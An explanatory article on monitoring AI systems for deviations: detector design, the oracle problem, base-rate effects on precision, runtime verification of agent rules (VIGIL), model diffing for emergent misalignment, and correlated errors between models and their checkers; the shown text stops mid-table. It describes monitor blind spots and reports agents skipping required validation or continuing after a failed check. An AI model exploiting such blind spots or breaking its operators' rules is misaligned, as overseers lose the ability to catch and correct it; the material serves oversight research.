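# Monitoring AI systems for deviations from expected behaviour, and the failures this misses

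## What does a deviation detector do?

A deviation detector compares what a system does with what somebody expected it to do, and raises an alarm when the two differ enough. Banks use these detectors to monitor card payments, factories to monitor machinery, and network operators to monitor login attempts. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) traces the first formal definitions of "discordant observations" to the nineteenth century, and defines an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality".

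Developers can seldom prove in advance that a neural network will behave correctly on every input, so they often add a second component, called a monitor, that checks the network while it runs. The recorded sequence of actions and observations from one run is called a trace. In *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, Kaakai and Raffi (2023) describe the monitor's main job in industry as detecting any deviation of the deployed AI component from its expected behaviour, as well as early signs of a dangerous failure.

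An alarm does not stop an AI system by itself. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) class anomaly detection as "passive" oversight, meaning that no human watches the system continuously. The alert calls in a person, who still needs some way to intervene. They treat the ability to detect failures as the one thing every form of oversight needs.

### The five parts

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its invoices under three rules: the agent may pay only approved suppliers, it needs a human's sign-off for any payment above 10,000 euros, and every payment must match an invoice. No rule forbids paying the same invoice twice. A monitor checks each payment against the rules before the money leaves the account.

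Like every deviation detector, that monitor has five parts. The table compares it with a real one that Kaakai and Raffi built for a Renault plant. At the plant, a neural network classifies photographs of rear-axle welds as compliant or non-compliant, and their monitor checks whether each photograph is suitable for the network to classify.

| Part | Invoice agent | Weld inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Supplier, amount, invoice number and sign-off for each payment | The photograph that goes into the network |
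| Expectation | The three rules | Brightness and blur within the range where the network performs well |
| Measure of difference | Number of rules the payment breaks | Brightness and blur of the image, set against that range |
| Threshold | One broken rule | The limits of the range, which the engineers found by testing |
| Response | Hold the payment and alert an accountant | A controller combines the alarm with the network's verdict into a final "safe output" |

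A detector raises an alarm when *d*(*o*, *E*) ≥ τ, where *o* is the observation, *E* the expectation, *d* the measure of difference and τ the threshold. In the statistical version given by Ruff and colleagues, the expectation is a probability distribution of normal behaviour with density *p*⁺, and an observation *x* is an anomaly when *p*⁺(*x*) ≤ τ. The inequality is reversed because a low density means a large difference. Outside a few cases, such as some laws of physics, nobody knows the true *p*⁺, so the detector's builders have to estimate it from data.

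People choose all of these parts, and their choices are less principled than the formula makes them look. *Monitizer* (2024), which presents a software tool for tuning and comparing neural network monitors, describes the field as a search for good heuristics, with several parameters to set besides the threshold.

The choice of observation matters as much. A monitor that examines payments one at a time cannot compare two payments. Kaakai and Raffi discuss the same difficulty for a model whose output starts to oscillate. A single reading can look acceptable, and it takes several readings in a row to confirm the fault. They propose monitoring the present, the near past and the near future together, though their published results cover only the present.

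### Where the expectation comes from

The expectation can be a specification, which is a set of rules written in advance, as in the invoice example. It can also come from a second system, as when two separately written programs receive the same input and a disagreement between them raises the alarm. Past behaviour can serve too, either as the output of an earlier version or as a baseline, which is a statistical estimate of what usually happens. Other detectors learn what is normal from examples that somebody believes to be free of failures. Many monitors for neural networks work this way. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual method, which is to fit a model of "safe" inputs to the network's training data and reject whatever falls outside it. A person or a language model can also act as a judge, reading the trace and deciding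 whether it fits what the user wanted.

Some detectors start from a list of bad behaviours. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), calls this signature detection and contrasts it with anomaly detection, which treats everything unusual as suspect. For a signature detector, the expectation is that nothing on the list occurs. It detects known attacks quickly and precisely but is poor at detecting new ones. An anomaly detector has a chance of catching new attacks, but an attacker can gradually train it to treat their activities as normal.

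### The oracle problem

A detector needs some information about the right answer to recognise a wrong one. Software testers have long faced the same problem. They use the term "test oracle", which William Howden introduced in 1978, for a procedure that tells correct behaviour from incorrect. The difficulty of obtaining one is called the oracle problem. An oracle is easy to obtain for a program that squares numbers, but people write many programs because they do not know the answer. Elaine Weyuker called such programs "non-testable" in 1982.

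*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) compares the oracle a tester actually has, *D*, with an imaginary oracle, *G*, that always gives the right verdict. *D* is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. An unsound monitor misses failures, and an incomplete one raises false alarms. The paper notes that an oracle cannot in general be both sound and complete, and that *G* is unknowable in all but the most trivial cases.

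So testers use substitutes for *G*, and each substitute depends on an assumption. A formal specification may leave out relevant behaviour, and according to Barr and colleagues, specifications go out of date quickly where they exist at all. Comparing a program with its previous version assumes that the previous version was right. When no other substitute works, a human decides, using norms and background knowledge that nobody has formalised. But human judgment is unreliable too. In one experiment that Barr and colleagues cite, people reviewed the output of Daikon, a tool that monitors a running program and generates rules the program seems to obey. They misjudged half of the incorrect rules.

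The invoice agent's monitor is in the same position. The company wants to know whether it owes each payment. The monitor applies the three rules instead because a program can check them.

### Deviation and harm

A deviation detector compares behaviour with what was expected, as a substitute for checking directly for harm. It can therefore flag an unusual payment that is harmless and miss a harmful one that looks normal.

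| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Deviates from the rules** | The agent pays a fraudster who is not on the supplier list. The alarm is correct. | The agent pays a genuine bill of 12,000 euros that a manager approved by telephone, so the log holds no sign-off. The alarm is false. |
| **Keeps to the rules** | The agent pays a valid invoice for 4,000 euros a second time. There is no alarm, and the company loses 4,000 euros. | The agent pays an approved supplier 800 euros, once. There is no alarm and no need for one. |

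Guérin and colleagues make the same separation for image classifiers. Much research aims to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning inputs unlike those the network trained on, but they argue that this is only a proxy for what a safety engineer needs, which is to detect the inputs the network gets wrong. In one illustration, they progressively brighten the small photographs that a network classifies. The network is right on 93.7% of the original test images, 80.4% at brightness factor 2, 55.2% at factor 3 and 37.9% at factor 4. A monitor that rejected every image at factor 2 as abnormal would discard a correct answer in about four in five rejections, and one that accepted every original image as normal would let through the 6.3% that the network misclassifies.

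They then tested six monitoring methods on two network designs and 27 OOD datasets, and concluded that very good scores at spotting unusual inputs can give a false impression of safety. The scores also didn't show which monitor was best at catching errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set monitors' thresholds, adopts their definition of success. It adds that the network usually gets some of its training data wrong, even though OOD research counts that data as normal by definition.

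Guérin and colleagues can score a monitor against real errors because their test images are labelled. A monitor in service has no labels, and deviation is often the only signal available while the system runs. It is therefore reasonable to build the detector on deviation, but this doesn't justify grading it on deviation when labels are available. Deviations also aren't always bad. Ruff and colleagues give the example of cancer patients who survive unusually long, which a researcher would be delighted to find.

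### What people want and what they wrote down

The invoice table has a bottom-left cell because the company's specification differs from its intent. The specification is the three rules, while the intent is whatever the people responsible want, written down or not, which here includes paying each bill once. Kaakai and Raffi define expected behaviour as the intent "specified at the system level", which covers only the part of the intent that somebody specified. A harmful behaviour that the specification fails to forbid, such as the second payment of 4,000 euros, is an omission. A monitor that enforces the specification cannot report it, for reasons explained later. The mismatch also runs the other way, since the rules flag the bill that the manager approved by telephone, although nobody at the company objects to it.

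A monitor can detect failures that nobody foresaw. Suppose a scanning fault makes the agent read 940 euros as 94,000. Nobody imagined this fault when drafting the rules, but the monitor still stops the payment because it exceeds 10,000 euros and lacks a sign-off. Software testers also find unforeseen bugs by feeding a program random inputs and waiting for it to crash. They can do this without a specification of the program because they use what Barr and colleagues call implicit oracles, which rest on general knowledge, such as that a crash is nearly always a fault. A monitor can also miss failures that are easy to foresee. Double payment is among the first things any accountant would think of, but the monitor misses it because nobody wrote a rule against it.

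Whether a behaviour is undetectable also depends on the detector. Ruff and colleagues describe group anomalies, sets of observations that are each normal alone but strange in combination. Two payments of one invoice are an example. To catch them, the company would have to include earlier payments in what the monitor observes and pairs of payments in what it expects. A longer record alone would not help, because both payments match an invoice and satisfy all three rules. Until the company makes both changes, double payment is in the monitor's blind spot, the set of harmful behaviours that raise no alarm however well the monitor runs.

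### Measuring a detector, and the base-rate problem

Four measures recur in the literature. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that raise one. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. A stricter alarm threshold lowers both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. The fourth measure, AUROC, summarises a detector's performance across all possible thresholds. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate. AUROC equals the chance that the detector scores a random anomalous case above a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

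Precision depends on something that the other three leave out, namely how rare harm is. Suppose the invoice agent completes 1,000,000 runs, of which 10 are harmful, and its monitor has a detection rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The monitor flags 9.9 of the harmful runs on average. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,990 harmless ones, which is about 1,000. Precision is then

9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.0098,

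or about one correct alarm in a hundred. The AUROC of this monitor would be about 0.99 or higher.

Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000, using a hypothetical small computer installation that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of all alarms would be real. Improving the detection rate hardly changes this proportion. In the invoice example, raising it from 99% to 100% adds an average of 0.1 correct alarms, while cutting the false alarm rate a hundredfold, to 0.001%, raises precision to about one half.

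Whether it would be enough for half of the alarms to be real depends on the people who answer them. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of power stations, mills and ships suggested to him that most operators stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false. Manheim and Homewood list alert fatigue as one way human control fails. The detectors Axelsson reviewed are 25 years old and their scores no longer matter, but the arithmetic applies to any monitor that looks for rare events.

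All these rates also depend on what the tester counted as a hit. An independent French laboratory evaluated the weld monitor on 11,000 images and found recall of 0.90 to 1.0 and precision of 0.68 to 0.79, depending on the kind of disturbance. Kaakai and Raffi stress recall because a missed bad weld is dangerous. But the laboratory counted an alarm as correct when the image was noticeably blurred, too dark or too bright. The figures therefore measure how well the monitor finds degraded images. The test did not measure how many misjudged welds it catches.

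A detection rate depends on the test set in the same way. Testers compute it on cases they already know to be harmful, so the oracle problem applies here too. Axelsson reports that in a large evaluation for the American defence research agency DARPA, detection rates fell sharply when the attacks were new to the detectors. Suppose that five of the ten harmful runs in the invoice example are double payments, which the monitor misses and the test set does not include. The monitor's true detection rate is then about 50%, but its measured rate is still 99%. Spot checks of the runs that raise no alarm would be unlikely to reveal the error, because only about five of these nearly 999,000 runs are harmful. Any single one is still safe with a probability of more than 99.999%.

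## How does a monitor compare behaviour with written rules or with a second system?

Runtime verification is the checking of a running system against written rules. An older technique, model checking, examines every possible execution of a system, which requires a precise model of the system and often an unmanageable amount of memory. Runtime verification examines only the current execution. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, point out that it therefore also works on black boxes, systems for which nobody has a model, such as large neural networks. However, it establishes nothing about executions that did not happen.

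### From a rule to a state machine

A monitor needs its rule in a form that a program can process. Many tools use linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 and which adds a few operators about time to ordinary logic. G *p* means that *p* holds at every step of the trace. F *p* means that *p* holds at some step, now or later. *p* U *q* means that *q* happens at some step and that *p* holds at every step before it. For a single invoice above 10,000 euros, the company's sign-off rule becomes

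¬pay U sign,

or "no payment until a sign-off".

LTL formulas describe infinite traces because engineers often apply them to systems meant to run indefinitely, but a monitor sees only the beginning of such a trace. Bauer and colleagues therefore use three verdicts. The verdict is "violated" if no continuation of the trace would satisfy the rule, "satisfied" if every continuation would, and "not yet known" otherwise. They argue that two verdicts would mislead. For example, if nobody has signed or paid an invoice, the sign-off rule hasn't been broken, but someone could still break it later.

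A program can build the monitor from the formula automatically:

1. It constructs two automata, which are machines that read a trace event by event. One accepts every infinite trace that satisfies the rule, and the other accepts every infinite trace that breaks it.
2. In each automaton, it marks the states from which at least one acceptable continuation remains.
3. It converts both into deterministic machines, which have exactly one next state for each event, and runs them side by side.
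4. When the first machine leaves its marked states, nothing can satisfy the rule any more and the verdict is "violated". When the second machine leaves its marked states, nothing can break the rule any more and the verdict is "satisfied".
5. It merges the states that behave alike, which gives the smallest deterministic monitor for the rule.

For the sign-off rule, the resulting monitor has three states. It starts in "not yet known" and stays there while neither event occurs. A sign-off moves it to "satisfied", and a payment without a sign-off moves it to "violated". It never leaves either of these states, so it can stop checking that invoice. The method also guarantees that the monitor reaches a verdict as early as possible. In theory, the monitor can be doubly exponentially larger than the formula, but when Bauer and colleagues built monitors for 54 published specifications, the number of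 states was in the same range as the length of the formula.

A run involves many invoices, so the company starts a separate copy of the machine each time the agent opens an invoice above 10,000 euros. The last column of the table covers a broader rule, which requires every large payment in the run to come after its own sign-off.

| Event | Invoice 301 (12,000 euros) | Invoice 302 (15,000 euros) | All large payments |
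|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent opens invoice 301 | Not yet known | | Not yet known |
| 2. A manager signs off invoice 301 | Satisfied | | Not yet known |
| 3. The agent opens invoice 302 | Satisfied | Not yet known | Not yet known |
| 4. The agent requests payment of invoice 301 | Satisfied | Not yet known | Not yet known |
| 5. The agent requests payment of invoice 302 | Satisfied | Violated | Violated |

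The monitor can never mark the broader rule as "satisfied", because another large invoice could always arrive. It also has to match each sign-off to its own invoice. If the company had written the rule as "no large payment before a sign-off", event 2 would have satisfied it and the monitor would have let the payment at event 5 through.

After event 5, the monitor for all large payments stays in "violated" permanently. If the company blocks payments whenever the monitor is in that state, the agent can never pay anything again, even though the 15,000 euros never left the account. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) traces this problem to confusing attempts with effects. A blocked request belongs in the audit log, but it had no effect on the outside world. The paper proposes a gate that checks whether the current request is permissible given what has happened so far. The gate would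 block the payment of invoice 302 at event 5 but allow it once a manager had signed. Resetting the monitor after each refusal would be a poor substitute, because it could also erase approvals that later decisions depend on.

### Rules that can never receive a verdict

The sign-off rule is what computer scientists call a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. Liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens, are much harder to monitor. An example is "every valid invoice eventually gets paid". "Safety" is a technical term here, and violating a safety property is not necessarily dangerous.

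*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the definitions of safety and liveness that the field still uses. A property *P* is a safety property if every execution that violates *P* has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy *P*. The violation therefore occurs at an identifiable moment and cannot be repaired later. *P* is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies *P*. The rule that every invoice is eventually paid is a liveness property, because the agent could still pay any outstanding invoice later. This means that no finite trace violates the rule. A monitor can't confirm that the rule is satisfied either, since a new invoice could arrive and remain unpaid, so its verdict is always "not yet known".

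Many ordinary rules combine a safety property with a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property *P* is the intersection of one of each. Let *S* be the smallest safety property that contains *P*, and let *L* contain every execution that is either in *P* or outside *S*. Then *L* is a liveness property, and the executions in both *S* and *L* are exactly those in *P*. The rule ¬pay U sign combines "no payment comes before the sign-off" with "the sign-off eventually happens", but the company wanted only the first part. If a manager rejects an invoice and the agent never pays it, the formula is false even though nobody did anything wrong. The monitor never reports this, because a "violated" verdict can come only from the safety part of a rule.

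In 2006, Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks formalised which rules are worth monitoring. They call a rule monitorable after a given trace if some finite continuation of that trace would show that the rule is satisfied or violated (Bauer, 2010, *Monitorability of ω-regular languages*). The rule "every request will eventually be answered" fails this test from the first event. Bauer also proved that no simple inspection of a formula's structure can determine in general whether it is monitorable. The decision problem is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a fast general method for problems in that class.

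Rules on which a monitor can never reach a verdict are common in practice. Bauer and colleagues took 97 usable LTL formulas from a public collection of specifications that engineers had written for real systems. For 43 of them, the generated monitor had a single state, and its verdict was always "not yet known". These formulas may be good descriptions of what a system should do, but a monitor that raises an alarm only on a definite verdict will never raise one for them.

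A monitor may still miss some violations of a rule that passes Pnueli and Zaks's test. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* gives the example "failure never occurs and eventually success is reached". This rule passes their test because a failure would show that it had been broken. Several other definitions exclude it, with good reason, since a system that hangs, with neither failure nor success, breaks the rule without ever triggering a verdict. Bauer and colleagues construct a monitorable rule for which the monitor gives identical output at every step of two endless runs, although one run satisfies the rule and the other breaks it. An absence of alarms is therefore weaker evidence of compliance for some rules than for others.

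Engineers can often avoid the problem by adding a deadline. "Every valid invoice gets paid within 30 days" is a safety property, because any violation is final on day 31. But someone has to choose the deadline, and the monitor raises a false alarm if the agent has a good reason to pay on day 31. Alternatively, engineers can treat the end of the run as the end of the trace and judge unfinished obligations then. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) opposes this for monitoring in general, because a monitor observes only the beginning of a longer behaviour. This objection is strong for a server that runs for years, but weaker for an AI agent that receives a task, works for twenty minutes and stops, because the agent's trace does end.

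### Rules for AI agents

Companies increasingly give their agents "skills", packages of instructions, scripts and tools for a particular kind of work. The instructions often contain rules, such as asking for confirmation before deleting anything, but usually only the agent itself enforces them. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that enforces these rules from outside the agent.

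Their main example is a software pipeline for a self-driving car. An agent processes dashcam video to produce masks, which are image regions marking moving objects such as pedestrians. Because the camera moves with the car, the agent first estimates the camera's motion and subtracts it. In a run based on a recorded agent execution, the agent samples the video at the required rate, estimates the motion, uses the estimate to produce the masks and checks the format of the finished masks. Each of these calls is permissible on its own, and the final output passes its check. But one rule requires the agent to validate certain intermediate results, including the motion estimate, before a later step uses them, and the agent does not validate the estimate. A wrong estimate can make a pedestrian look like part of the static background, and the car's planning software may then fail to avoid the pedestrian.

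A filter that inspects one call at a time can't detect this, because the fault is an event missing from the trace. VIGIL checks the trace as a whole, in four steps:

1. It converts the agent's raw tool calls into a uniform list of events with named arguments, so that it can recognise the same motion estimate when the agent produces it and when a later step uses it.
2. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, translates the written rules into a small formal language. The language has forms for common patterns, such as "A only after B" and "A must be followed by B within the next few events". A variable can tie two events to the same object, which also solves the problem of matching sign-offs to invoices.
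3. A constraint solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, receives the recorded facts and the rule. If they contradict each other, the agent has broken the rule.
4. VIGIL blocks the offending call and reports which event caused the contradiction.

The language model only drafts the rules and deterministic programs make the decision, so a malicious document that has misled the agent cannot also sway the monitor.

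Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which broke a rule. They compared it with two earlier tools, AgentSpec and Progent, which check each action as the agent proposes it, and with a language model that assessed each run as a whole.

| Monitor | Violations found (of 72) | False alarms (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language model as judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
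| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

VIGIL's advantage depends on the kind of violation. AgentDojo is a public benchmark of attacks on agents in which a single action usually reveals the violation. On it, VIGIL found 298 violations with 35 false alarms, and the language model found 297 with 34. The ability to remember and connect events matters most when a rule concerns their order. When Li and colleagues removed the component that identifies the arguments of each call, recall on the 152 runs fell from 95.8% to 63.9%.

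The precision of 89.6% is high partly because nearly half of the test runs contained a violation. If only one run in a hundred contained one, the same detection and false alarm rates would give a precision of about 9%. The researchers also ran a less artificial trial on skills distributed by companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks, using harmless stand-ins for the external tools. In 216 runs, VIGIL raised 44 alarms, of which the researchers confirmed 34, or about 77%. In one of these runs, the Databricks instructions required the agent to stop if a command-line tool was missing or out of date. The version check did not return the required result, but the agent continued.

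One of the violations VIGIL missed involved a script called `secure_archive.py`. The rules required an integrity check between writing an archive and deleting the original file, but the script did both internally, so neither action appeared in the trace. VIGIL treats any action missing from its record as not having happened, which is correct only if the record is complete. One false alarm came from the translation step. The original rule restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the language model dropped the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged the agent for moving a single appointment.

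These tests measure how well VIGIL finds broken rules. For part of the test set, the researchers selected runs whose instructions stated an enforceable rule, so harm that no rule mentions did not count as a miss. VIGIL stops the self-driving pipeline because a written rule requires intermediate results to be validated. In another case from the company trial, a set of software-testing skills left out an obligation that arose only when an agent combined them. VIGIL caught the breach after the researchers supplied the missing rule, which they derived from a warning in the documentation of LLVM, a widely used compiler project.

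### What each monitor can see

Whether a rule is enforceable depends on the information that reaches the monitor. Ferrando states the condition exactly. Let *b*(τ) be the correct verdict on a trace τ, and let obs(τ) be the part of the trace that the monitor sees. A monitor that always gives the correct verdict exists if and only if

obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies *b*(τ) = *b*(τ′)

for all traces τ and τ′ that can occur. In words, two traces that look the same to the monitor must deserve the same verdict. When they don't, no improvement to the monitor's logic will help.

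Ferrando demonstrated this with an agent that responds to computer incidents. The agent can repair a system and send reports to outsiders, and two monitors check it. A temporal monitor allows a repair only if there was an approval within the last six steps and a saved checkpoint within the last three. It also blocks reports that another component has labelled as secret, but it has no access to a report's text or destination. A content monitor can read only the text and destination. It compares the destination with a list of permitted addresses and searches the text for a marker that stands for a leaked password.

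The test consisted of seven scripted sequences with 34 tool decisions, of which 6 were unsafe and 28 safe.

| Active monitors | Unsafe requests that went through (of 6) | Safe requests blocked (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| Temporal monitor only | 2 | 0 |
| Content monitor only | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The temporal monitor let through a report to an unapproved address and a secret report falsely labelled "not secret". The content monitor allowed one repair without approval and another whose approval was too old. Each monitor worked as designed but missed violations that depended on information it did not have. Using both monitors gave a perfect score, but this is little evidence of how they would perform with real agents, because Ferrando wrote the unsafe requests and the rules together and the test did not use a language model.

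In a second experiment, Ferrando deliberately removed information. Each approval now covered one incident, and the monitors had to decide on eight requests to send a report, six of them unsafe. With full information, the monitors made no mistakes. When Ferrando deleted the incident numbers, an approval for incident A let through a report about incident B. When the temporal monitor could see the reports but not the approvals, it blocked both legitimate reports. Even discarding events that seem irrelevant can change a verdict, because the temporal monitor measures an approval's age by counting the events it receives. If some of the events in between never reach it, an old approval seems more recent than it is.

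### A second system as the expectation

Ferrando also checked the temporal monitor itself by comparing it with a separately written program that evaluates the same rule. The two programs processed every sequence of up to four events drawn from six possible events, which required 5,910 comparisons, and never disagreed. This is good evidence that the monitor applies the rule correctly to short sequences. The comparison did not test whether six steps is a sensible age limit for an approval, because both programs took that number as given.

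In differential testing, a software engineer feeds the same input to two or more programs that ought to give the same answer. If the answers differ, the engineer can tell that at least one program is wrong, even without knowing the right answer.

Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, are the classic application. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Xuejun Yang and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the checksum each version printed at the end. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

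Much of the work on Csmith went into ensuring that a disagreement between compilers indicates a bug. The C standard leaves the effect of some operations undefined, so two correct compilers can produce different results for a program that uses them. Csmith has to avoid generating such programs, or its users would get too many false alarms. This problem is much worse with language models. Two good models seldom answer an open question in the same words, so a developer who compares their outputs directly finds differences almost everywhere, most of them harmless. The method works better when only a few answers are possible, such as "approve" or "hold" for a payment.

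### Comparing a model with its predecessor

A developer who releases a new version of an AI model can use the old version as the second system. Researchers call this comparison "model diffing", after the diff programs that list the changes between two versions of a file. Because the models' answers differ so often in wording, much of this research compares their internal activity instead. A common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks this activity down into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts.

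In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used this approach to study emergent misalignment, which occurs when further training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They compared a model's features before and after such training. Several features that had become more active corresponded to misaligned characters, and one "toxic persona" feature most strongly controlled the bad behaviour. Its activity could also help predict whether a model would misbehave. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour.

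Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues found an even simpler signal in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They fed a model random text, unrelated to its specialised training data, before and after that training and took the difference between its internal activations on the first few words. When they added this difference back into the model, it produced text that resembled the training data. The signal may be less useful on ordinary releases, because mixing general text into the specialised training largely removed it.

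Both studies compare a model with a further-trained copy of itself, but a new release often has a different design from its predecessor. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), by Thomas Jiralerspong and Trenton Bricken, compares models with different designs. A crosscoder learns a single set of features for two models, and their version reserves some features for each model alone. Without specifying what to look for, they found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in one of Alibaba's Qwen models and a mechanism for refusing copyrighted material in one of OpenAI's open models.

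These results show that model diffing can reveal changes that nobody thought to test for, which a written rule cannot do. A person must still decide which changes are faults, since improvements also appear as differences. The method also misses any fault that the new model inherited from the old one.

### When both systems make the same mistake

Engineers proposed N-version programming for aircraft and other critical systems, hoping that separately written programs would rarely share faults. The method runs several versions of a program and takes a vote on their outputs. If each version fails on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on one input in a million.

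John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that determines from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately but from the same specification, and every version had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers accepted it. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

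The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and on average a version failed on about 0.07% of the inputs. Under independence, the expected number of inputs on which at least two versions fail is

1,000,000 × (1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁),

where *P*₀ is the chance that no version fails and *P*₁ the chance that exactly one does. With the failure rates that the researchers measured, this comes to about 126. The actual number was 1,255, ten times as many, and on two of the inputs eight versions failed at once. The difference amounts to about a hundred standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it.

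Part of the explanation is that some inputs are simply harder than others. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had worked out the consequences a year earlier. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input *x*. The probability that two independently written versions both fail on a random input is then

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term on the right is what independence predicts. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Suppose that 99% of inputs never cause a failure and that each version fails on a tenth of the remaining 1%. Each version then fails on one input in a thousand, but two versions fail together on one in ten thousand, a hundred times as often as independence predicts. This can happen even if the programmers did not copy from each other or make the same mistake.

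A comparison can detect some joint failures, because two programs that give different wrong answers still disagree. Knight and Leveson counted all joint failures, so their figures overstate how often a comparison would miss a failure. For a yes-or-no decision, however, there is only one wrong answer, so two programs that are both wrong always agree.

Recent measurements suggest that language models often make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models and found that, on one public leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate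 models had highly correlated errors even when their designs and developers differed. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues used a similarity measure that corrects for accuracy and also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. They also found that language models acting as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves.

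These studies predate the strongest current models, and exam questions may not represent an agent's work. If the trend has continued, replacing a weak checking model with a strong one improves accuracy but makes the checker's errors less independent of the agent's. This matters because a comparison catches an agent's error only when the checker does not repeat it. If the checker also errs on half of the cases that the agent gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those, the comparison misses 30% of the agent's errors, however accurate the checker is on other cases.

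Choosing a checker from another company removes some of the shared errors. Ferrando's experiment suggests that giving the checker different information could also reduce them. The invoice company could have a second model approve every payment before it leaves the account. If that model receives the same invoice and the same three rules as the agent, it will agree with the agent and approve the second payment of 4,000 euros. A much simpler program with access to last month's bank statement could detect that the money had already gone out.

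## How does a monitor detect a departure from past behaviour?

The invoice company can also detect double payments from its own payment records. Suppose the agent has averaged 200 payments a day, with a standard deviation of 15, when a software bug starts causing 3% of invoices to be paid twice. This adds about 6 payments a day, or 0.4 standard deviations. A monitor that compares each day with this baseline can detect the increase even if nobody at the company thought about duplicates. The time this takes depends on the statistic the monitor computes.

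### A threshold on one quantity

The simplest detector converts the day's count *x* into standard deviations above the average,

*z* = (*x* − μ) / σ,

and raises an alarm when *z* is at least 3. With μ = 200 and σ = 15, the limit is 245 payments. Walter Shewhart developed control charts with limits of this kind for factories in the 1920s.

If the daily counts are independent and normally distributed, the count on an ordinary day has a 0.00135 probability of reaching the limit, so there is one false alarm every 741 days on average. The bug raises this probability only to 0.00466, because the count must still be 2.6 standard deviations above its new average of 206 to reach the limit. The average wait for an alarm is therefore 1/0.00466, or about 215 days, and by then the agent has made about 1,290 duplicate payments.

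The threshold is slow because it is applied to each day's count separately. A few months in which the count is usually a little too high are good evidence of a change, but the detector doesn't use the counts from earlier days.

### Adding up small differences

In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page published a test that remembers. His cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the differences from the baseline:

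*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *k*), with an alarm when *S*ₜ exceeds *h*.

The constant *k* is an allowance that the test subtracts every day, and engineers usually set it to half the shift they want to detect, which is 0.2 here. On ordinary days the total therefore tends to fall by 0.2, and after the bug appears it tends to rise by 0.2. The maximum with zero stops a long quiet period from building up a credit that would hide a later increase. Five days might look like this:

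| Day | Payments | *z* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 194 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 218 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 206 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 215 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

No day comes near 245 payments, but the total is already a quarter of the way to an alarm at *h* = 8.

To estimate how long an alarm takes, Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, use an approximation that David Siegmund published in 1985. The average number of days before an alarm is

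(e^(−2Δ*b*) + 2Δ*b* − 1) / (2Δ²),

where Δ is the shift minus *k*, and *b* = *h* + 1.166. With *h* = 8, *b* is 9.166. Without the bug, Δ = −0.2 and the formula gives a false alarm about every 430 days. With the bug, Δ = +0.2 and the average delay is about 34 days. The table compares several settings.

| Detector | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after the bug | Duplicates paid by then |
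|---|---|---|---|
| Daily limit, 3 standard deviations | 741 days | 215 days | 1,290 |
| Daily limit, 2 standard deviations | 44 days | 18 days | 110 |
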